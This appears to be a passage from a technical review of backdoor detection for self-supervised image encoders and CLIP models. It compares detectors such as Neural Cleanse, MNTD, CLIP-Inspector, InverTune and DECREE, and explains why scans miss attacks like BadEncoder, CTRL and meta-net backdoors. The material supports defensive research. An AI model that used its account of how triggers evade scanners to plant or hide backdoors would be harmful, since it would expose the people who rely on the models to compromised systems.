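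Zheng and colleagues report that encoders poisoned on CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 48.32% on CIFAR-10, 36.55% on STL-10 and 38.28% on GTSRB. The matching accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10 indicate that these were SSL-Backdoor encoders trained with BYOL. The ASR was slightly higher on GTSRB, which has no airplanes, than on STL-10, which has them.

Zheng and colleagues define ASR as the share of triggered images that the classifier assigns to the target class. GTSRB has no "airplane" class, so some traffic sign must have served as the target for the GTSRB figure, and their definition does not determine which. If 38.28% of triggered images did go to one sign, that is far more than the 2.3% expected from an even division among 43 classes. In that case, the backdoor was active in a classifier with no class for the original target, and a scan that passed this classifier as clean was wrong.

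Feng and colleagues left the ASR blank for their STL-10 and GTSRB classifiers, so it is unknown whether the triggered images in those two cases went to one class, as the argument implies, or to several. The rest of this explanation is inferred from other results.

#### The triggered images may not all get one label

The embeddings of triggered images may not be close enough for the classifier head to assign them all to the same class. Feng and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees between two embeddings. This difference doesn't matter if the target lies well inside a class's region, but if the target lies near a boundary between classes, the head may put some triggered images on one side and some on the other.

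A target that has no class in the downstream task seems more likely to lie near a decision boundary, because the classifier head never trained on similar images. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues saw triggered inputs spread over several vehicle classes in a task without trucks, though they used CTRL, an attack that clusters embeddings less tightly than BadEncoder does.

BadEncoder may also split triggered images among classes. With one of Jia and colleagues' three truck photographs, the ASR was 11.64%. It would have been close to 0% or 100% if all the triggered images had received the same label, so the classifier must have assigned them to at least two classes.

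Neural Cleanse's search accepts a pattern only when it sends more than 99% of images to one class, so a trigger that sends 60% to one class and 40% to another fails for both. The search then has to find a stronger pattern, usually with a larger mask, which shrinks the backdoored class's advantage. The same applies to any weak backdoor. SSL-Backdoor's trigger, for example, worked on fewer than half of the images even on CIFAR-10, so the inequality δₜ ≤ |T| doesn't hold for it.

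Both detectors also missed CTRL, but a weak backdoor does not explain this result. Zheng and colleagues measured ASRs between 60.47% and 81.84% for CTRL on CIFAR-10, well above SSL-Backdoor's. CTRL changes the whole image faintly, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that covers a small area.

#### The trigger may not be small enough

Neural Cleanse also works only if the trigger is much smaller than the changes that move images into ordinary classes. Jia and colleagues' default trigger is a 10 × 10 white square that covers 9.8% of a 32 × 32 image. In Liu and colleagues' test on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, Neural Cleanse found no trigger that covered more than 6% of the image.

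STL-10 closely resembles CIFAR-10. It also has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and Jia and colleagues shrank its pictures to 32 × 32 pixels. Neural Cleanse might therefore have missed the 10 × 10 square on STL-10 even if no encoder had been involved.

The scores on STL-10 fit this account. Neural Cleanse gave 1.251 when the target was a truck, which is an STL-10 class, and 1.23 when it was a digit, which is not. If the missing class had hidden the backdoor, the truck score should have been clearly higher. Both scores are slightly below the clean CIFAR-10 classifier's 1.32, which suggests that the scan detected nothing in either case.

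On the other two tasks, the missing class may matter more. Neural Cleanse scored 1.940 on GTSRB when the target was a traffic sign and 1.49 when it was a digit. Wang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse can detect larger triggers on some tasks, up to 18% of the image for handwritten digits, so a 9.8% square may not be too large for SVHN. This is consistent with the detections Feng and colleagues reported on SVHN, but not with the miss Jia and colleagues reported.

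A scan with a smaller trigger would directly test whether trigger size explains the earlier misses. Jia and colleagues found that a 5 × 5 square, 2.4% of the image, was enough for a high ASR on STL-10. In Liu and colleagues' test, Neural Cleanse found every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image. If it also detected the 5 × 5 trigger in an STL-10 classifier, size would be the likely explanation, but if it failed, something about the encoder would have to be responsible.

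#### The search may not find the trigger

The search can miss a small trigger because gradient descent can settle on a larger pattern than necessary. This probably isn't the whole problem, since Feng and colleagues' own detector does find small patterns in encoders of this type by searching for a pattern that makes embeddings similar.

In Feng and colleagues' test, ABS scored only 0.44 and 0.36 on the tasks without the target class, whereas a perfect reconstruction of the trigger would score close to 1.00 if all triggered images went to one class. ABS's ranking rule may partly explain the low scores, though no experiment has checked this. The rule puts neurons that raise the outputs for two classes by similar amounts near the bottom. A neuron that moves embeddings towards a target between two classes would raise both, so ABS could discard the compromised neuron before trying to reconstruct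 a trigger.

The missing class is therefore probably an indirect cause. It makes the target more likely to lie near a boundary, which splits the triggered images between labels and weakens the signal, but it doesn't remove the backdoor from the classifier. Researchers could measure the split by stamping the known trigger on test images of the "wrong" task and counting how many the classifier assigns to each label.

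### Newer attacks and a newer detector

Later tests found more misses on tasks that do have the target class. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) describes a backdoor whose trigger alters the whole image and varies from image to image. The paper reports Neural Cleanse scores for six downstream classifiers, three built on encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and three on encoders pre-trained on STL-10. The attack succeeded 97.97% to 99.76% of the time, but the scores were only 0.88 to 1.61. In *DSBA* (2026), the score also stayed below 2 on every downstream dataset tested.

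The 2024 paper attributes the misses to the varying trigger, because Neural Cleanse assumes one pattern that works on all pictures. That is a good reason to expect failure in this case, but it can't be the general explanation, since BadEncoder's fixed white square led to similar scores on SVHN and STL-10.

MMBD, a more recent classifier detector, has done no better in its original form. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested it on DRUPE, an encoder attack that makes triggered inputs more dispersed and more like clean ones. The researchers trained five GTSRB classifiers on backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders and scanned each classifier five times. MMBD detected the backdoor in one of the 25 scans (4%), while the paper's modified version detected it in 60%.

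That improvement shows that some evidence of the backdoor survives in the downstream classifier, even when the attack disguises the triggered inputs. But the DRUPE experiment included only five models, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the modified detector would be. Because all five were backdoored, the experiment also doesn't measure false alarms.

Most of these results come from papers that introduce a new attack or a rival detector, and a poor score for Neural Cleanse supports the case for either. The papers generally use it as a comparison, with standard settings, and do not try to adapt it to classifiers built on encoders. Their scores therefore show how existing tools perform without adaptation, and a specialist may be able to get better results.

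### MNTD on downstream classifiers

MNTD does not rely on trigger size because it compares a classifier's outputs with those of many shadow models. Jia and colleagues tested it on STL-10, this time with clean controls. They made a backdoored version of one clean encoder, then trained ten classifiers on each of the two encoders.

To build the detector, the researchers trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored shadow classifiers on the STL-10 training set. All 400 had the same architecture as the encoder and head combined, and the backdoored ones had triggers between 2 × 2 and 10 × 10 pixels. They then trained 50 meta-classifiers and applied each to the 20 suspect classifiers.

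The average accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing, with a standard deviation of 0.00. Each meta-classifier must therefore have classified ten of the 20 correctly, or very close to ten. Random guesses would have varied more between meta-classifiers, so the simplest explanation is that each one labeled all 20 the same way, either clean or backdoored.

Jia and colleagues suspect that MNTD failed because BadEncoder does not tamper with the training of the downstream classifier. The shadow classifiers learned their backdoors during supervised training on STL-10, but the suspect classifiers inherited theirs from an encoder trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. The meta-classifiers may therefore have learned to detect signs that inherited backdoors do not produce. Their training data also included no clean classifiers built on a pre-trained encoder, so all the suspect classifiers may have been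 equally unlike that data.

The 20 classifiers are also much weaker evidence than 20 independent models would be, because ten share one encoder, ten share another, and only the heads differ within each group. The test shows only that MNTD could not distinguish one backdoored encoder from its clean original when given classifiers with STL-10 heads. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more shadow models might help.

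Jia and colleagues also tried MNTD without a head, treating the embeddings as if they were class scores. They trained 200 clean shadow encoders on 2% of the pre-training data and made a backdoored version of each. Using so little data avoids most of the computation that makes MNTD look impractical for encoders. On three clean and three backdoored encoders, the average accuracy was 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.17. The average is close to chance, though the larger spread shows that the meta-classifiers did not all fail in the same way. Six encoders are too few to tell whether the problem was the small amount of data or the lack of a shared coordinate system between encoders.

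### The cost of covering enough tasks

The workaround is practical for a single task, and most of the time goes into training the classifier head. Feng and colleagues' three heads took 60.41 minutes to train for SVHN, 14.61 for STL-10 and 37.07 for GTSRB, nearly two hours in total. Neural Cleanse then took about 5 minutes to scan each ten-class task and 16 for GTSRB, which has 43 classes. ABS took about 3 minutes per task.

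The amount of extra work depends on who is scanning. A company that wants the encoder for a single product already has the labelled pictures and will train a head anyway. It can then scan the finished classifier, which is the one whose behaviour it cares about, in minutes. The result is still unreliable, and the lack of an obvious target class should not reassure the company, because the classifier has to give triggered images some label.

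A site that distributes encoders has a harder job because it doesn't know which tasks its users will choose and may have no labelled data for many of them. It has to train another head for each task it checks, and the published scans give little reason to think that an encoder is clean if it passes a few of them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends scanning the encoder itself instead of relying only on checks of downstream classifiers.

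## Zero-shot models, which have no classifier head

A CLIP model used zero-shot has no trained head. To classify images with it, a user must first write a list of captions, and that list turns the model into a classifier. Feng and colleagues call it evident that existing scanners do not apply to zero-shot prediction, because "there is no classifier to scan". That is true only of the downloaded file, before the captions are added.

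### A list of captions is a temporary head

Given K captions t₁, …, t_K, CLIP assigns image x to class i with probability

p(i | x) = exp(sim(f(x), g(tᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(f(x), g(tⱼ))/τ),

where f and g are the image and text encoders, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all K captions. This function, a softmax, turns the K similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1.

The caption embeddings act as the head's weights, so the user can compute them once and reuse them for every picture. CLIP treats captions similarly during training. Each batch contains 32,768 image–caption pairs, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes the batch as a made-up classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

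Neural Cleanse can run on a zero-shot model because the K similarities are class scores, and their gradients can be computed with respect to the pixels. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version on 50 CLIP classifiers without changing the models' architecture. It performed badly, for reasons discussed below.

The choice of caption templates also changes the head's weights, so a defender should scan with the templates that the application will use. On ImageNet, the template "A photo of a {label}." gave 1.3 points more accuracy than the bare class name, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5 points.

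### When the target is not on the list

Suppose, as an invented example, that the attack target is the caption "a photo of a mushroom". The backdoored model gives triggered images embeddings close to that caption, the behaviour that *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2024), a paper on run-time checks, describes. The defender scans with captions for truck, ship and dog. Two triggered images have these similarities:

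| Caption | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (not on the defender's list) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Truck | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Ship | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Dog | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With τ = 0.01, the lowest value CLIP's training allows, both images would get a probability of 99.98% for "mushroom" if the list included it. On the defender's list, the same embeddings give image A a probability of 66.5% for "truck" and image B 66.5% for "ship".

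If the other triggered images divide in the same way, the attacker's trigger sends about half of them to each class, far below the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires, so the scan may miss the backdoor. If every triggered image resembled image A, the model would classify them all as "truck". The scan could then find an unusually small mask for "truck" and correctly flag the model, but identify the wrong target.

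A trained head can also lack the target class, but it stays the same after the scan. A zero-shot user can add "mushroom" to the list of class names in seconds, which creates a new classifier that the earlier result does not cover. This makes scanning even harder for a site that distributes models, because its users can change their lists at any time.

### The cost of a longer list

A longer list of captions would cover more targets, but Neural Cleanse needs a separate search for each caption. Feng and colleagues' GTSRB scan took about 22 seconds per class. If each caption took as long, scanning the 1,000 ImageNet class names would take roughly six hours, and scanning the 500,000 search terms OpenAI used to collect CLIP's training data would take roughly 130 days. Even that list would not contain every sentence an attacker could choose.

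These estimates are probably too low for CLIP, because the timings come from a small encoder trained on CIFAR-10. Jindal and colleagues report six hours for 50 classes on an A100 GPU, or 7.2 minutes per class, which is about 19 times as long as the small encoder took. At this rate, 1,000 captions would take five days on one GPU, and 500,000 would take nearly seven years. But their models recompute the caption embeddings for every image, so ordinary zero-shot CLIP should be faster. A defender with many GPUs could also run the searches in parallel, because they are independent.

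Testing more captions also produces more false alarms at a fixed threshold. If a clean model's mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 23 of 1,000 captions would fall more than two standard deviations below the average. The usual cut-off for the Anomaly Index would then flag nearly every clean model, so a defender testing many captions needs a stricter cut-off.

### Backdoors in prompt-tuned CLIP

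Jindal and colleagues designed their detector, CLIP-Inspector, for customers who pay a provider to adapt CLIP to their own classes. The provider uses prompt tuning, which replaces the hand-written words around a class name with learned vectors. In the version they study, CoCoOp, a small two-layer network called the meta-net produces some of these vectors separately for each image. The probability of class i becomes

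p(i | x) = exp(sim(f(x), g(h(x), cᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(f(x), g(h(x), cⱼ))/τ),

where h is the meta-net and cᵢ is the name of class i. The provider trains the meta-net and leaves both encoders frozen.

A dishonest provider can put a backdoor in the meta-net. In BadCLIP, an attack by Bai and colleagues, the trigger changes the image's embedding only slightly, but it makes the meta-net produce nearly the same vectors for every triggered image. Those vectors change the caption embeddings so that the target class's caption becomes the best match. In an ordinary backdoored CLIP model, the trigger instead moves the image's embedding towards that of the target caption.

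A scanner that examines only the encoders cannot detect this backdoor, because the clean and backdoored models have identical encoders. The defender has to test the whole classifier, including the meta-net and the class names.

### How CLIP-Inspector searches

CLIP-Inspector needs the model's weights, a list of candidate classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images that do not belong to any of those classes. For each candidate class c, it searches for a single perturbation δ, a pattern that it adds to every image:

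min over δ: −(1/|D|) Σ [ l_c(x + δ) − max over k ≠ c of l_k(x + δ) ], for x in D,

with no value in δ larger than 4/255 in either direction.

D is the set of images, and l_k(x) is the similarity between image x and the caption for class k. The term in brackets is the similarity for class c minus the highest similarity for any other class. A limit of 4/255 allows each colour value to change by at most four of its 255 steps, which is hard to see, but the pattern may cover the whole image.

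The search starts from random noise and takes 32 steps, one for each batch of 32 images. After each step, CLIP-Inspector cuts back any value that exceeds the limit. It then adds the finished pattern to held-out images and measures how many of them the model assigns to class c.

Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of patterns that all succeed, whereas CLIP-Inspector gives every pattern the same size limit and compares how well they succeed. A faint pattern should rarely move images into an ordinary class within 32 steps, but the backdoor makes this easy for the target class.

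On BadCLIP models for four datasets, the margin objective produced triggers for the target class that worked on 91.09% of images, while its triggers for the other classes worked on 4.62%. Maximising only the target's similarity gave 77.66% and 5.37%. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, fell between the two.

The anomaly score combines the ASR of the reconstructed trigger with the average loss during the search:

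S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c),

where each z is the number of standard deviations from the mean over all candidate classes. A backdoored class should have a high ASR and a low loss, and both raise S. CLIP-Inspector standardises the S values in the same way and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

That threshold looks low for 50 classes. If a clean model's scores were normally distributed, the highest of 50 would exceed 2 about two times in three, yet CLIP-Inspector flagged only one of ten clean models. An additional rule may explain why it flagged so few. In one experiment, Jindal and colleagues disregard a high score because the reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than half of the images. Such a rule would easily separate the models on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, where the trigger for the target class worked on 7.51% of images in the clean model and on 73.33%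 to 99.02% in the four backdoored ones.

### Results on 50 models

Jindal and colleagues trained one clean model and four models with different backdoors on each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, missing two of the 40 backdoored models and flagging one of the ten clean ones. Labeling every model as backdoored would have been correct for 40 of them, so the AUROC is more informative than the accuracy.

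The comparison includes Pixel Backdoor, a newer trigger-inversion method that penalises the number of changed pixels.

| Detector | AUROC | Target classes found (of 40) | Other classes flagged | Time for 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 | 3 | Under 1 hour |
| Pixel Backdoor, adapted | 0.687 | 24 | 55 | 8 hours |
| Neural Cleanse, adapted | 0.495 | 4 | 140 | 6 hours |

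Jindal and colleagues say the older methods do poorly because they favor sparse triggers, which change few pixels. CLIP's input has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and a faint trigger over the whole image may change all of them. Pixel Backdoor penalizes a small change to a pixel as much as a large one, so such a trigger gets close to the maximum penalty. Neural Cleanse instead penalizes the sum of the mask values. Changing every pixel by 4/255 requires a sum of at least 787, about the same as a solid 28 × 28 patch. Its penalty therefore doesn't favor the faint pattern over the patch, and Jindal and colleagues report that such searches tend to push a few pixels to extreme values.

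Results for the other attacks complicate this explanation. Pixel Backdoor found all ten targets of Blended, an attack whose visible trigger covers the whole image. Neural Cleanse found none of the ten targets of SIBA, whose trigger changes only about 3% of the pixels. SIBA's average ASR was 66%, so Neural Cleanse's 99% requirement may have been a bigger obstacle than the trigger's shape.

Neural Cleanse found some evidence of the backdoors on Caltech101, where the target class's mask had a size of 9,875 in the clean model and between 575 and 4,896 in the backdoored ones. But it identified only one of the four targets, perhaps because mask sizes varied too much among ordinary classes for the targets' smaller masks to stand out.

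CLIP-Inspector's reconstructed triggers seem to capture the actual backdoors. Jindal and colleagues added these triggers to correctly labelled images and fine-tuned the backdoored models on the images, which reduced the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1%. Fine-tuning reduced it only to 47.0% with triggers reconstructed for the wrong class, and to 64.6% with clean images alone. The choice of class should have mattered much less if the triggers were arbitrary patterns that happen to fool CLIP.

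### Where CLIP-Inspector falls short

The list of 50 candidate classes always included the true target. For datasets with fewer than 50 classes, the list contained every class, but a random list of 50 from ImageNet's 1,000 classes would include the target only 5% of the time. The reported accuracy therefore assumes that the defender has already narrowed the search to a list that includes the target.

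A customer who supplied the class names can meet this condition by scanning all of them. At the reported speed, scanning ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 20 lists of 50 would take less than 20 hours, though running 20 scans would also create more opportunities for false alarms. Someone who downloads a general-purpose CLIP model has no complete list of classes to scan.

All three errors occurred on datasets whose classes CLIP has difficulty telling apart: aircraft models, textures and satellite images. Jindal and colleagues attribute the errors to this ambiguity. The satellite dataset also has only ten classes, and with ten values, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. A backdoored class can therefore exceed the threshold of 2 by only a small margin.

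The image requirement is easier to meet. Reducing the number of images from 1,000 to 500 lowered the average ASR of the reconstructed triggers on BadCLIP models from 95% to 89%, and using 100 images lowered it to 60%. Using images from the model's own task raised the average only from 95% to 98.6%, so a defender loses little by using unrelated images.

Jindal and colleagues also tested ten backdoors that respond only to the exact trigger and ignore close copies. They were weaker, with an average ASR of 64% instead of 99%, and CLIP-Inspector detected eight of them by the paper's count. That count includes a model whose reconstructed trigger worked on 32% of images but excludes another whose trigger worked on 31%. Applying the same 50% minimum to both models lowers the count to seven.

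The search does not need a meta-net, so it can also run on ordinary CLIP classifiers. Jindal and colleagues poisoned three copies of CLIP's image encoder, each with a different trigger, and ran CLIP-Inspector unchanged. It flagged all three models and identified the right target each time. This is a counterexample to the claim that class-by-class scanning cannot work without a trained head, but three models are too few to show how often it would succeed.

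### Finding the target with one search

In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid a separate search for every caption by looking for one perturbation that makes a CLIP model misclassify as many images as possible, without specifying a class. They argue that a backdoor makes the target class the easiest wrong class to reach, so the errors should be concentrated in that class.

The defender classifies a set of images with and without the perturbation and compares the results:

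target = argmax over y of [ P_adv(y) − P_clean(y) ].

P_clean(y) is the share of unmodified images that the model assigns to class y, and P_adv(y) is the share after the perturbation. Subtracting P_clean(y) from P_adv(y) removes any bias the model already had toward a class. The perturbation need not resemble the attacker's trigger. Sun and colleagues found that the perturbation and the trigger gave images quite different embeddings, although both moved those embeddings closer to that of the target's caption.

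InverTune assumes that the attack is on the image encoder and that the defender has full access to the model. The defender has clean images but none of the poisoned data, and does not know the attack's target. The method also needs a list of captions. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 clean images from ImageNet and used the 1,000 ImageNet class names as captions.

The formula identifies the target class in a model already suspected of having a backdoor. It can't show whether the model has one, because some class will have the largest increase even in a clean model. Sun and colleagues expect a clean model's errors to be spread roughly evenly over the classes, but their rule has no threshold for how uneven the errors must be to indicate a backdoor.

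InverTune tested six attacks with "mushroom" as the target, and the formula gave "mushroom" every time. It then reconstructed a trigger for that class and fine-tuned the neurons that responded most strongly to the trigger. All figures in the table are percentages except the increase, which is in percentage points. "BadCLIP" here means the attack by Liang and colleagues that alters the image encoder, not the prompt-tuning attack of the same name.

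| Attack | Increase in "mushroom" predictions | ASR before repair | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 97.23 | 98.36 | 0.49 | 58.32 | 55.25 |
| Blended | 61.06 | 96.35 | 0.14 | 58.74 | 53.50 |
| BadNet | 39.33 | 87.73 | 0.02 | 58.21 | 56.12 |
| SIG | 37.40 | 82.57 | 0.28 | 58.30 | 54.27 |
| WaNet | 26.38 | 96.18 | 0.09 | 58.64 | 54.76 |
| BadEncoder | 4.20 | 80.13 | 1.02 | 53.10 | 55.84 |

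The repair worked well against all six attacks and usually lowered accuracy by two to five points. Knowing the target only partly explains this result, because the average attack success rate remained at 53% when Sun and colleagues skipped the trigger reconstruction and fine-tuned the model with the original perturbation.

The evidence for identifying the target is less consistent. BadCLIP produced a clear increase of 97 points, but BadEncoder produced only 4.20 for "mushroom", with "pillow" next at 0.58. BadEncoder's own trigger worked on 80% of images, so the backdoor was strong, and the perturbation must have caused most of its errors without activating it. The increase is enough to rank "mushroom" first, but whether it would stand out as suspicious depends on how large the biggest increase is in clean models.

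With WaNet, InverTune nearly picked a related class instead of the true target. Predictions of "mushroom", the target, rose by 26.38 points, and those of "agaric", a kind of mushroom, rose by 25.99. Sun and colleagues see this as support for their claim that InverTune can handle targets outside its list, because a related class will probably take the place of a missing target. The near-tie makes this plausible for a mushroom, but the experiment does not test the claim because the target was on the list. Some possible captions also have no closely related ImageNet class. For example, one of the text targets in Feng and colleagues' CLIP experiments was the digit "one", and ImageNet has no digit classes.

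### Searching without a caption list

*SEER* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) searches for the target text and the image trigger together in the embedding space that CLIP's two encoders share, so the defender does not have to guess the target in advance. Zhu, Ning and colleagues report a detection rate above 92% without training data or knowledge of downstream tasks. Jindal and colleagues argue that SEER would still miss a backdoor in a meta-net because it looks for a fault in the encoders.

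*Assimilation Matters* (2025) also needs no list of targets, but it covers text triggers and backdoors in the text encoder. On 3,600 backdoored and clean models, its detector reached an F1 score of 89.90%. F1 is high only if the detector finds most of the backdoored models and most of its alarms are correct. The paper also reports features in OpenAI's official CLIP model that behave like a backdoor although nobody planted them. Finding such a feature does not necessarily mean the model was attacked, and the only way to learn how often this causes false alarms is to test the detector on clean CLIP models.

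## Replacing the target label with embedding similarity

An encoder trained only on images has no captions or text encoder for a detector to search. Feng and colleagues built their 2023 detector, DECREE, for this case. It replaces the target label with the similarity between embeddings, which a defender can measure on any encoder. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which introduces a method for detecting individual triggered inputs, credits DECREE as the first work to check whether an encoder has a backdoor.

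### What a label does in trigger inversion

Neural Cleanse uses the class labels twice. During each search, every step of gradient descent changes the pattern to raise the score of the class under test. After the searches, the method compares the masks it found for the different classes. A mask of size 60 means little by itself, but it is suspicious if the other classes need masks of size 300.

A bare encoder supplies neither a direction nor a comparison, so a detector for encoders has to replace both.

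Dropping only the target label is not enough. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, did this for classifiers to avoid a separate search for every class. They split the classifier into its convolutional layers f and the layers h on top, then learn a mask m over the features that f produces:

min over m: Σ [ L(h(f(x) · m), y) − L(h(f(x) · (1 − m)), y) ].

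Here y is the correct label of the clean image x, and L is the classification loss. The mask settles near 1 for features that the classifier needs to recognise clean images and near 0 for the rest, which are suspect. A second network then learns to make small changes to images that move the suspect features as far as possible and leave the others in place. Its output approximates triggered images without a specified target.

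The method still needs correctly labelled images and the layers h, which are in effect a classifier head, whereas an encoder has only f. Xu, Huang and colleagues also designed it to repair models and clean up inputs, so it does not detect whether a model has a backdoor.

### Agreement in place of a target

DECREE needs no classification head or labels because it relies on how similar the embeddings of triggered images are to one another. If the backdoor places all of these embeddings close to the attack target, they must also be close to one another, so a defender can measure their similarity without knowing the target.

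Feng and colleagues found that triggered images had an average similarity of 0.99 on a backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder but only 0.29 on a clean one.

These measurements used the real trigger, which a defender doesn't have. DECREE therefore searches for a pattern that makes the embeddings of stamped images similar, and measures how large that pattern has to be. It stamps a pattern Δ on each image through a mask m, as Neural Cleanse does, where m is the fraction of each pixel that the pattern replaces.

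For an encoder f and a batch of N stamped images x′₁, …, x′_N, the average similarity is

S(m, Δ) = (1/N²) Σₚ Σ_q sim(f(x′ₚ), f(x′_q)),

and DECREE solves

min over m and Δ: |m|, subject to S(m, Δ) > 0.99.

The double sum includes each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1, but with DECREE's batches of 128 images, these terms change the average by less than 0.01.

Feng and colleagues print the stamping formula with the mask reversed, so that it marks the part of the image that stays, but their objective still minimizes the mask's size. With the formula as printed, the search could set the mask to zero, cover every image completely with the pattern and get a perfect similarity, so all encoders would score zero. Their published trigger sizes make sense only if the mask marks the part that is replaced.

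A little algebra shows what takes over the label's role in the search. Let uₚ be the embedding of stamped image p, scaled to length 1. Then

S = ‖ (1/N) Σₚ uₚ ‖²,

the squared length of the average embedding. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel and have a short average, while vectors that all point the same way have an average of length 1. To increase S, gradient descent pushes each embedding towards the batch's current average. That average is the direction the label used to give, but the images determine it themselves and it moves during the search. In a backdoored encoder, the easiest place for the images to meet should be the region around the attack target.

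Every encoder, clean or backdoored, has a pattern that satisfies the constraint, because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all the stamped images identical, and identical images have identical embeddings. The evidence of a backdoor is therefore the small size of the pattern DECREE finds, not the fact that it finds one. A clean encoder should need a much larger pattern to produce similar embeddings for a ship and a dog.

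DECREE needs some images for the search, but they can be unlabelled. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 in their main tests. With 50 images, the score of their backdoored encoders hardly changed (0.034 instead of 0.037). They give no matching figures for clean encoders, so it is unclear whether using so few images would cause false alarms. The images normally come from the encoder's own pre-training data, which *BackdoorIDS* describes as a serious drawback for anyone using a third-party encoder. However, DECREE can also run on substitute images.

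### The score and its threshold

DECREE divides the size of the mask it finds by the largest size an input can have:

score = |m| / |x_max|.

For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the denominator is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, because each pixel has three colour channels. For a 224 × 224 image, it is 150,528. Dividing by the input size lets DECREE use one threshold for both, and it classifies an encoder as backdoored if the score is below 0.1.

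In one example from Feng and colleagues, the trigger was a 10 × 10 white square, which has a size of 300. The search on a backdoored ResNet18 encoder returned a mask of size 143.7, and the search on a clean one returned 472.7:

- backdoored: 143.7 / 3,072 = 0.047
- clean: 472.7 / 3,072 = 0.154

Only the backdoored encoder fell below the threshold. The mask found in it was concentrated near the lower right corner, where the real trigger was, while the mask found in the clean encoder was scattered over almost the whole picture.

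DECREE's fixed threshold replaces the label list less well than average similarity replaces the target label. Neural Cleanse estimates a normal mask size from the other classes of the same classifier, so it adjusts automatically to each new model. DECREE produces only one number per encoder, so its threshold must be based on what clean encoders are already known to score.

Feng and colleagues defend the value of 0.1 by varying the size of the trigger. They argue that a trigger covering more than a fifth of the image would be too conspicuous to use, and all the smaller ones they tried produced scores well below 0.1. The colour of the trigger made a larger difference:

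| Trigger | Share of the image covered | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| White, 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 0.012 |
| White, 7 × 7 | 4.8% | 0.014 |
| White, 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 0.037 |
| White, 12 × 12 | 14.0% | 0.044 |
| White, 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 0.049 |
| Purple, 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 0.081 |
| Green, 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 0.082 |

DECREE handles large patches much better than Neural Cleanse did on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, where Neural Cleanse found no trigger covering more than 6% of the image. One reason is that the reconstructed trigger can be far smaller than the real one. The 14 × 14 square has a size of 588, but DECREE's mask for it averaged only 151. Feng and colleagues think the encoder learns just part of the trigger, so part of it is enough to activate the backdoor.

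The coloured squares leave a much smaller margin for error. Their scores are averages over five encoders, and with an average of 0.082, a single encoder could easily score above 0.1 and pass as clean. The paper does not explain why the results differ between white and coloured squares.

These experiments also provide no evidence about clean encoders, which must score above the threshold for it to be useful. Feng and colleagues show clean examples for other networks, which scored 0.118 for a ResNet34 encoder trained on CIFAR-10, 0.191 for a ResNet50 encoder trained on the same data, 0.111 for one trained on ImageNet and 0.167 for CLIP. The ImageNet score is about 10% above the threshold.

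On large images, the search also seems to return a much larger mask than necessary. The real trigger in the ImageNet example was a 24 × 24 square with a size of 1,728 and a score of 0.011. DECREE returned a mask more than four times as large, with a size of 7,932 and a score of 0.053. Either gradient descent missed the smaller solution or the real trigger fell slightly short of the 0.99 similarity that DECREE requires. The backdoored encoder still scored less than half as high as the clean one, but a search that came closer to the smallest mask might separate them further.

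### Results on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. The targets were images of a "priority" traffic sign from GTSRB, a digit "one" from SVHN and a truck from STL-10. In one group of CLIP encoders, the target was instead a set of captions containing the word "priority", "one" or "truck".

| Encoders | Clean encoders flagged | "Priority" backdoors found | "One" backdoors found | "Truck" backdoors found |
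|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 2 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| CLIP, image target | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| CLIP, text target | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

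DECREE found 330 of the 333 backdoors and wrongly flagged two clean encoders. By target dataset, its accuracy was 99.1% for GTSRB and STL-10 and 97.7% for SVHN. Its AUROC was 0.998 over all 444 encoders, 0.999 for the CIFAR-10 encoders alone, and 1.000 for the ImageNet and CLIP encoders, so a defender who knows the pre-training data could choose a better threshold than 0.1.

This result is far better than those from scanning downstream classifiers when the defender doesn't know the right task. The three targets come from three different datasets, and DECREE received no information about any of them.

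DECREE's weakest result was 87.5% accuracy, on CLIP encoders with "one" captions as the target. It classified all 12 clean encoders correctly but missed three of the 12 backdoored ones, or 25%.

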